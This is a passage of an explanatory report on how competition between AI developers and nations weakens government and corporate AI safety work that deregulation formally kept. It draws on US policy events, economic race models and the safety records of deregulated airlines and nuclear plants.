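# How competitive pressure erodes AI safety work that deregulation left in place

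## What it means for safety work to survive only on paper

AI safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, writing technical standards, researching safeguards and reviewing models before release. Governments and companies do this work, and in the United States much of it rests on voluntary agreements between them. Since 2025 the US government has been cutting AI regulation to stay ahead of China, while promising to keep the part of this work that guards against serious harm. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether the work keeps its funding, staff and influence under those conditions or continues in name only.

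The dispute began with the AI Safety Institute, a small office that the Biden administration had set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write guidelines for safe AI and test new models. On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, it directed his advisers to identify anything done under the old order that might obstruct the new policy, but Trump did not abolish the institute.

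A month later the institute looked finished anyway. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described press reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The firings targeted workers still on probation, which typically lasts a year at US agencies, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation. The country's AI safety office could therefore lose most of its staff without anyone making a decision about AI safety.

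These reports described a plan, which may differ from what NIST actually lost. The office survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described it as the body that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

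### The promise: cut red tape, keep what is critical

Governments in this position usually promise that they will clear away rules that hold the industry back and that the work that really matters for safety will carry on. Vice President JD Vance made the case for clearing away rules at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

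The Trump administration made both deregulation and the evaluation of risky models official policy in July 2025, in a strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The White House's outline, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with a race for "global dominance" and lists both as parts of the same program. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directed the White House budget office to work with every agency to find and then revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also directed agencies to withhold AI funding from states whose AI rules might make the funding less effective. Finally, it called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, to make sure that none rested on a legal theory that unduly burdened AI innovation.

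Under the same document, CAISI was to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, look for hidden malicious behavior in foreign systems, and help other agencies run their own evaluations. It was also to join a military research program on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. Federal agencies were to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The administration wanted stricter requirements than before for synthetic DNA. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy it from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement replacing voluntary attestation.

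The safety half of the plan has real content but lacks the means to carry it out. The testing recommendations include no funding or staffing figures. CAISI was to evaluate models "in partnership with" their developers, which gave it no way to insist, and developers kept the choice between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed. These gaps are ordinary in a strategy paper, and money and authority could have followed, but readers cannot settle the argument about the plan from its text alone. Axios (2025) saw it as permission for industry to move as fast as it liked in the name of global competition. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the plan, saw an administration that took the risks seriously and preferred oversight and research to sweeping regulation.

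The tension was already there in June, when Lutnick announced the renaming. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and, in the next sentence, that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory.

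### Structural deregulation and decoupling

A safety function is any standing activity meant to find or reduce serious harm from AI, such as CAISI's model testing or a company's own review before a launch. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier developer's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, a framework might bar the company from releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until filters block such requests and the model's files are secure against theft.

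A safety function is spared when a deregulating government leaves it formally in place. A spared function erodes if it still exists but loses resources, independence, output or influence on decisions. Two older ideas, one from law and one from sociology, describe how that can happen.

*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how American presidents weaken an agency without changing its rules. It defines structural deregulation as an attack on an agency's capacity to carry out the tasks Congress gave it. A president can leave posts empty, rely on temporary leaders, sideline experts, move resources elsewhere, overload staff with busywork or damage the agency's reputation. If half of an agency's inspectors leave and nobody replaces them, the agency does half as many inspections, even though the law on inspections hasn't changed.

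Freeman and Jacobs use the term "substantive deregulation" for the repeal or weakening of particular rules, which typically has to follow public procedures and can be challenged in court. Staffing decisions mostly escape both checks, because the main US statute on administrative procedure exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements. Freeman and Jacobs are concerned with steps that incapacitate an institution, not ordinary swings in policy or enforcement priorities, so one symptom alone proves little. Meyer reported that neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute had a permanent head in February 2025, but NIST's director had left to run a private standards organization, which is little evidence of a campaign against her agency.

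Sociologists call the separation of formal procedures from daily work decoupling, and it can happen without a hostile president. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. The procedures bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they work. When a procedure conflicts with practical demands, close inspection would only document the conflict, so the organization keeps the procedure, lets daily work diverge from it and avoids comparing the two. In their example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore information on cure rates. The AI equivalent would be a safety review that meets before every launch and files its minutes but has never changed a launch date.

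They expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise, and AI safety work is an extreme case because an accident that a test prevented leaves no trace. They also insisted that decoupling need not be fraudulent. Staff may believe in the procedure and work hard at it, while boards and accrediting agencies take the formal structure at face value because that is easier than inspecting it. Sincere employees and satisfied overseers are therefore weak evidence that a safety function works.

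### How a spared function loses its force

Safety work that deregulation left in place can still erode in several ways, only one of which involves a government budget. An agency can lose money and staff, as in the NIST reports.

A political message can damage safety work without any change to its budget. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* leads with Vance telling the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he added that he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" entering the conference's conversations. Such a speech repeals nothing, but companies that voluntarily cooperate with government testers, and researchers considering joining a government testing team, learn from it how much their effort will count. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute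 and dropped societal issues such as bias and disinformation from its work. Meyer treated both events as part of one wider shift, though the sequence alone does not show that the speech influenced the British government.

Companies can also loosen their commitments, because frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, as some have done. A safety team may keep its budget and its place on the organization chart after the few people who knew how to run the hard tests have left.

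These routes can reinforce one another. A testing office that has lost staff examines fewer models, which makes it easier for a developer to relax its framework. Relaxing the framework may in turn persuade some of the developer's safety researchers that they are wasting their time. None of this is inevitable, and each step needs its own evidence.

### Five tests of whether a function is still real

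The space program offers a precedent for checking a safety function piece by piece. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, recalled that an inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster had found a "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of resources, personnel, independence and authority. The board expected to find that a vigorous safety organization had replaced it, but instead found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust program. NASA had a safety program at the time of both accidents, so the fact that the program existed did not show what condition it was in.

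For AI, five questions do most of the work.

1. **Does the function still have resources?** This covers money, computing power, skilled staff and a leader with a secure position. It is the easiest test to apply from outside, and for that reason people lean on it too heavily.

2. **Is it independent?** The staff must be able to reach an unwelcome finding and report it without the consent of anyone whom the finding would embarrass. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That bears directly on this test.

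3. **Does it have access to what it must examine?** A tester who sees a model for a few days through the public interface learns much less than one who has weeks with it before release and can switch off its safeguards. Under the 2025 reorganization CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so its access depends on their goodwill.

4. **Does it publish?** Output lets outsiders judge the work, and Meyer and Rowan listed the disappearance of performance data among the marks of decoupling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, found that CAISSI had stopped making its test reports public. Silence can have a good reason, since a report on how well a model helps with weapons may be unsafe to print. An office that publishes nothing has still given up the best proof that it is working.

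5. **Can it change a decision?** For AI the decision that counts is usually the release decision, a developer's choice to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the eve of the launch NASA managers held a teleconference with the contractor Thiokol, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

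The last test, whether the safety function ever changes a release, matters most and is the hardest to apply. A function that passes the other four tests but never changes a release is only keeping records. But a run of releases without delays could also mean that the models were safe, or that developers fixed problems early because they knew a review was coming. The useful evidence is a record of what happened after safety staff objected.

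A single change can also help safety work on one test and hurt it on another. Critics of CAISSI's new ties to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, ABC News reported. Both could be right, in which case the center would have more money but less independence.

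### Four readings, and what would favor each

The tests can show that a function has weakened. They cannot show why, and the explanations on offer point to different remedies.

People who hold the erosion reading blame competitive pressure, the expected disadvantage of being slower than a rival company or country. Carvao (2025), writing a month after the renaming, saw the new name as a turn toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" and away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability. If this reading is right, losses of safety work should be concentrated in the functions that can delay a release, and they should deepen when a rival pulls ahead. They should also appear inside companies, which the president's budget does not cover.

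A rival account attributes the weakening to politics and budget cutting. Freeman and Jacobs traced structural deregulation to presidents who want control over the bureaucracy, including Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan, who both governed before the AI race. The February 2025 reports fit this account well. The rule that exposed the AI Safety Institute applied to probationary employees whether or not they worked on AI, and Meyer pointed out that it equally threatened the part of NIST that administered subsidies for building U.S. chip factories. A government thinking only about the race with China would be unlikely to begin by cutting those staff. Even a fierce critic of the firings, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, spoke of the "unintended consequences of broad budget cuts". Similarly deep cuts in offices unrelated to AI, a quick recovery once the budget or the president changed,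 and company safety teams that held steady through the same months would all support this account.

Supporters of the administration reject the word "weakening". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called the new policy a "course-correction" from a Biden approach that was "fundamentally fear-based". Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit dominant companies. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship, and the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Supporters are describing a change in priorities, so the remaining work should improve if they are right. Outsiders can check whether money and people have moved from the abandoned topics to the retained ones, and whether there are more tests of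 dangerous capabilities and deeper access to models. If testing of cyber and biological risks shrank along with everything else, "course-correction" would be inaccurate.

The most optimistic reading is that competition can raise safety standards, and people on both sides of the argument over NIST hold it. Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing, "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards", which treats a standards agency as a means of winning the race. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that opposed the cuts, called them "a gift to China". The Action Plan contains a commercial version of the argument. In the text held by AGORA, the White House blamed slow adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It also warned that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. By this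 argument, developers whose models customers can trust should win business. Evidence for this reading would be safety spending that rises as competition intensifies, such as companies matching a competitor's stricter testing, buyers paying for it, or a government enlarging its testing center because the race has become closer.

More than one of these readings can be true at once, and different readings can apply to different functions. Competition and politics are the hardest to separate because they arrived together in the United States. The administration that disliked Biden's AI policy also cited the race with China as its reason for undoing it, so almost any cut at CAISI fits both explanations. Separating them requires looking beyond the agency's own history to cases where one was present without the other, such as companies that faced strong rivals while their government stayed the same,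 or older industries in which competition intensified while safety rules did not change.

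## Why theory expects competition to weaken protected safety work

The American record mixes the effects of competition and politics, but economists can separate them with a race model. The model includes only developers that want to finish first and can save time by taking fewer precautions, so if safety falls in the model, rivalry is the cause. The model also involves no repeal of rules, and each developer remains free to be as careful as it likes. Safety work that a deregulating government has left in place is in roughly the same position.

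### Two companies and one release date

Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI models. The first to release earns 100, or each earns 50 if they release together. A company that cuts its safety tests will release before a rival that keeps them, but the chance that its model fails badly rises from 2% to 10%. Such a failure costs the company 200 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

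If both keep their tests, they tie, and each expects 50 minus 2% of 200, or 46. If only one cuts its tests, it expects 100 minus 10% of 200, or 80. The expected payoffs in the other cases are calculated the same way.

| A company's expected earnings | Rival keeps its tests | Rival cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its tests | 46 | −4 |
| Company cuts its tests | 80 | 30 |

Each company does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 46 if the rival doesn't cut, and 30 instead of −4 if the rival does. So both companies cut, tie as they would have if neither had cut, and end up with 30 each instead of 46. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

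The result depends on how much a failure costs the company. Cutting tests raises its earnings from the race by 50 but adds 8 percentage points to its chance of failure, so cutting is profitable only if a failure costs less than 625 (50 divided by 0.08). Above that, the company earns more by keeping its tests, even if its rival has dropped them.

The decision depends on the cost to the company, which can be much smaller than the harm. If a failure does 1,000 of damage and strangers bear 800 of it, the company bears only 200 and still cuts safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

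### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can trim their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and much-cited paper, models that choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

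A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team shaves a sliver off its safety level, its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The price is extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the price balance at

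*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With *µ* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill level to the highest. Two fully hostile teams then choose half the maximum safety level, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety, but five still face a 60% risk. A higher *µ* always helps, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

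Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information can make disaster more likely. For two hostile teams at *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds if both teams know each other's. When capabilities are public, the leading team only has to worry about the runner-up, so the larger its lead, the more careful it can be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later qualified the finding with a model in which public information is less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly settles who wins.

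The effect of adding competitors is even less settled. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception: if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) also found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make everybody less reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which Polborn wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, found instead that more firms increase both speed and risk. Theory therefore gives fairly good grounds for worrying about rivalry, but poor grounds for saying that five developers are worse than three.

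### Newer models: less money for safety, or safety that cannot keep up

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closest to describing erosion as an agency or company would experience it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources toward speed, so safety loses money even though the industry as a whole has as much as before. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal would, on average, do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

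Safety work can also fall behind without losing any of its budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies at a stage when AI has begun to automate AI research. Each divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Each also gets the full benefit of arriving early and takes some of its rivals' chance at the commercial prize.

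Gan expressed the resulting pressure as a hurdle, the cut in danger that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. For *N* companies the hurdle is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). With three companies, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, nearly all of it due to competition for the prize. If a rule set the same speed for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

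Gan then raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but the companies also sped up, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research, up from 50%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share left a risk of about 4%. In another run, Gan made safety research a quarter more productive. The risk would have dropped to 63% if speed had stayed the same, but the companies went faster and it dropped only to 66%.

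Gan applied this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to adopt safety controls and outside audits. In the model, the accord can lower risk but does not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own speed. If one of the model's three companies alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under the rule.

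These percentages illustrate a mechanism rather than measure it. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the gap between racing and following a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

### When rivals can hold back

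In the two-company example, each company bore only the losses from its own failures. The game changes if one company's disaster would ruin both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the risk is high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. This happens when the chance of disaster exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

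Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out a fuller version in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at its own pace, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. Of all-out racing and mutual restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and *β* is how fast it shrinks with the rival's. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible at a risk of 0.9.

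In that middle range, much depends on what each firm can see and what it expects. A firm that can develop in secret for months builds a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, could shorten the period of secrecy. Information was a danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to what they see. The firms here can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

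Even so, openness doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms with little trust in their rival's rationality never stop, however good the monitoring. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more, but they raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

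The two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. The opponent's last move did predict them, since players tended to answer an unsafe choice with another. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. These results are exploratory and come from a stylized game without boards, engineers or regulators, but they give some reason to doubt that raising the loss from failure will change behavior as neatly as it does at 625 in the two-company example.

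### Why the safety team stays on the organization chart

If tests lose a company money, it could close the team that runs them. Race models don't explain why it would instead keep the team and get less out of it, but an older economics paper does. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, even where they could measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus.

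Their answer starts from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, and time spent on one is lost to the others. If an employer pays a bonus for a task it can measure, the worker gives up bonus pay for every hour spent on the unmeasured tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they spend more time drilling pupils for the test and less on what it doesn't measure. A larger bonus makes this worse, and an employer who cares about the unmeasured task may do best to offer no bonus at all.

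An AI developer can easily see its launch dates, benchmark scores and revenue, but not how hard a tester looked for problems, because a lazy search and a safe model both produce a clean report. Suppose a team has 40 hours to examine a new model. It spends 10 on the standard tests and the write-up, and 30 looking for failures that no standard test covers. If managers start praising teams that finish early, the team can cut 20 of those 30 hours and still file the same report. Its staff and budget haven't changed, and nobody has decided to weaken safety.

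Competition increases the reward for saving time, since each day saved is worth more when a rival is close. As a result, the parts of safety work that leave a record should outlast the parts that don't. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, though they reached it through a different argument.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that an employer can do better by giving hard-to-measure tasks to separate people and not paying them for speed. A safety team outside the product group fits that design, though less well if part of its pay is company stock that rises with each launch. The argument is also weaker for researchers who took the job because they worry about the technology. They will keep looking for failures without a bonus, at least while managers leave enough time for it.

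### When one company's safeguards depend on another's

Competition can also weaken safety work through a developer's written policy. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer's requirements depend on what its rivals do. Real clauses come with conditions, but a simplified version shows how such clauses interact.

Suppose three companies have safeguards at levels 10, 8 and 4, and the first two have each promised to stay at least one level above the weakest company. Both can fall to 5 without breaking their promises, and still truthfully tell the public that they are safer than the weakest company. If the third company then drops to 2, the other two can drop to 3. The weakest company, which promised nothing, determines how low the other two can go. Polborn reached a similar result with a different approach. In his model, the most reckless player alone determines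 which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

The rule permits a fall but does not require one. Without the rule, though, a company that wanted to drop from 10 to 5 would have to break or rewrite a public commitment, and either would attract attention. The problem arises because the third company has not adopted the rule. If it did, the rule would push levels up. That company would have to climb from 4 to 6 to get above its rivals at 5, they would have to climb in turn, and so on up to whatever ceiling technology allows.

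### The race to the top

The opposing theory also relies on companies watching each other. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market forces then push the others to adopt it. Recruitment is his main example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

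Amodei is an executive with a stake in the theory, but he acknowledges its limits. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, because a company does the most to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

The case gets stronger with reputation and liability added. A company known for carelessness may lose customers after an accident that a trusted company would survive, and courts can make it pay for harm to strangers. In the two-company example, cutting tests is worth 34 more than keeping them whatever the rival does (80 against 46, or 30 against −4). If a record of careful testing brings in recruits and contracts worth more than 34, keeping the tests becomes the better choice for both companies. More generally, keeping them pays when

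*R* + 0.08 × *C* > 50,

where *R* is the business value of a good safety reputation and *C* is what a failure costs the company. Neither has to do the job alone. If a failure costs 400, a reputation worth more than 18 is enough. Published methods work on the right-hand side, because a company that can test in a day instead of a month gives up little by testing.

Pessimists and optimists can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about the size of the quantities, especially *R*, which depends on what outsiders can observe. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. Even *Don't Rely on a Race to the Top*, a critical essay on LessWrong, grants that customers get upset about unreliable models and that developers hurry to fix them. A bank will quickly notice if a chatbot leaks account numbers,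 but it can't tell how thoroughly the developer checked whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Most victims of such a weapon would also not be the bank's customers. The race to the top should therefore work best for everyday reliability and worst for preventing rare catastrophes, which are the risks that deregulating governments usually promise to keep guarding against.

The two camps also disagree about *C* and the prize for speed. A company can't lose more to liability than it is worth, so if it is worth 400, no court can raise its cost of a failure to 625. The prize for being first is large if early leaders keep their customers and small if customers switch whenever a better model appears. Expensive gestures, such as Anthropic's pause on releases in November 2026, are a harder test of Amodei's theory than cheap ones because a rival can match them only by giving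 up its own sales.

### What the models leave out

Most of the newer models do not let developers choose how much safety work to do. Gan fixes the safety share and varies it by hand. In Fudenberg and Koh, safety knowledge advances at a speed that neither firm controls. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also a two-player race model, takes the rate of safety learning as given and the same for both sides. Such models can show companies developing AI faster than safety work progresses, but not companies neglecting that work. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do make safety a choice, so their results are stronger evidence on erosion.

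These models, too, treat each developer as a single decision-maker. A real company has safety staff who can object, quit or talk to a reporter, and a board that may or may not back them. The models also mostly leave out governments, so they cannot show whether competition or politics weakened a public testing office.

Another problem is that nobody has measured what a month's lead or a reputation for safety is worth to a frontier developer, or how much a skipped test adds to the chance of disaster. In the two-company example, if skipping a test added 30 percentage points to the risk of failure, cutting would be unprofitable whenever a failure cost more than 167. The example originally set that cost at 200, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Competition plausibly pushes companies to cut safety work under a wide range of assumptions, but only evidence from real industries can show how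 strong that pressure is.

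## What happened in airlines, nuclear power and other industries that kept their safety rules

Governments have opened several industries to competition while keeping their safety rules. The United States did this with airlines in 1978 and electricity in the late 1990s, and Sweden did it with car inspection in 2010. Researchers have compared safety before and after such reforms, or between firms with many rivals and firms with few. They found no sign of harm in nuclear power, mixed results in airlines and weaker inspections in vehicle testing. The space shuttle program had no market rivals, but its history shows how budget cuts and deadlines can weaken a safety office.

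### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled which routes American airlines flew and what they charged. The Airline Deregulation Act freed fares and routes but left safety rules with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Critics doubted those rules would be enough once airlines had to cut costs. One of them, the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had had a "deleterious effect upon carrier safety" (quoted in McKenzie, *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*).

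The accident record does not support him. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, counting every event that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year in one version of her model, and she found no rise in risk after 1978. This is only weak evidence that competition was harmless, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving anyway, and deregulation could have slowed the gains without reversing them. Her data also end eight years after the act and leave out commuter airlines.

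Rose mainly asked whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money. Such an airline can save cash now by servicing its planes less often or hiring less experienced crews, and any resulting accident will probably come later. She therefore compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the earlier year also keeps profits lost because of an accident from distorting the comparison. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and whatever changed for all airlines in a given year.

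In Rose's data, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is a typical amount of variation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That comparison makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

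The effect seemed to come mostly from smaller airlines. For the six largest, Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents. She also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident, from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at the largest airlines higher margins went with more reports. Incident data are less reliable than accident data, because a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes. Rose suggested that the largest airlines might differ because the FAA watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily in a bad year.

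Competition could harm airline safety by reducing profits, even if the rules stayed the same. Rose avoided claiming that deregulation had done this, a claim that would have required an estimate of deregulation's effect on profits.

According to BYU, the university that announced it, a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit goals, and that an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results differed from its goal in either direction. This may be because airlines are most tempted to trim maintenance when a small saving would be enough to reach the goal. Trimming wouldn't save enough for an airline far below its goal, and an airline far above it doesn't need the saving. If that is right, an AI developer a week behind its rival might be more tempted to skip tests than one a year behind.

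A common minimum standard, enforced by the FAA, is a more plausible explanation for airlines' safety record than the kind of race to the top that Amodei hopes for in AI, in which companies compete to be the safest. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, found that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that the mainstream ones differ little on it.

### Nuclear plants that had to earn their living

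American utilities traditionally sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. When states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Federal safety regulation still applied to every reactor.

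*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after utilities sold them, contrary to fears that it would decline. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that all reactors shared. Her measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. All of these measures improved, even though the sold plants were running more and so had more opportunity for things to go wrong. Earlier research had found that their generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

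Hausman thinks the profit motive explains the result. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it is idle. Suppose a reactor earns $500,000 for each day it operates, and a $2 million repair would remove a 10% chance of a 60-day shutdown. The repair avoids an expected loss of $3 million, so the owner will make it without being ordered to. A utility whose prices are set to cover its costs has less to gain from the same repair.

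The evidence that deregulation improved nuclear safety is weaker than the evidence that it did no harm. Unsafe events are rare, so Hausman's estimates are noisy. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed the data on initiating events after correcting what they saw as errors and found a much smaller effect. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, they could not distinguish it from zero. Hausman published a comment in reply. Even on Lei and Tsai's reading, the new owners did not make plants measurably less safe, which is evidence against the view that competition always erodes safety work.

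Hausman acknowledged that her data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller problems. She also expected the result to depend on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because a plant loses sales when it is shut down for a safety violation. An owner about to close a plant for good might still skip repairs, having little future income to protect.

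### Inspectors who compete for customers

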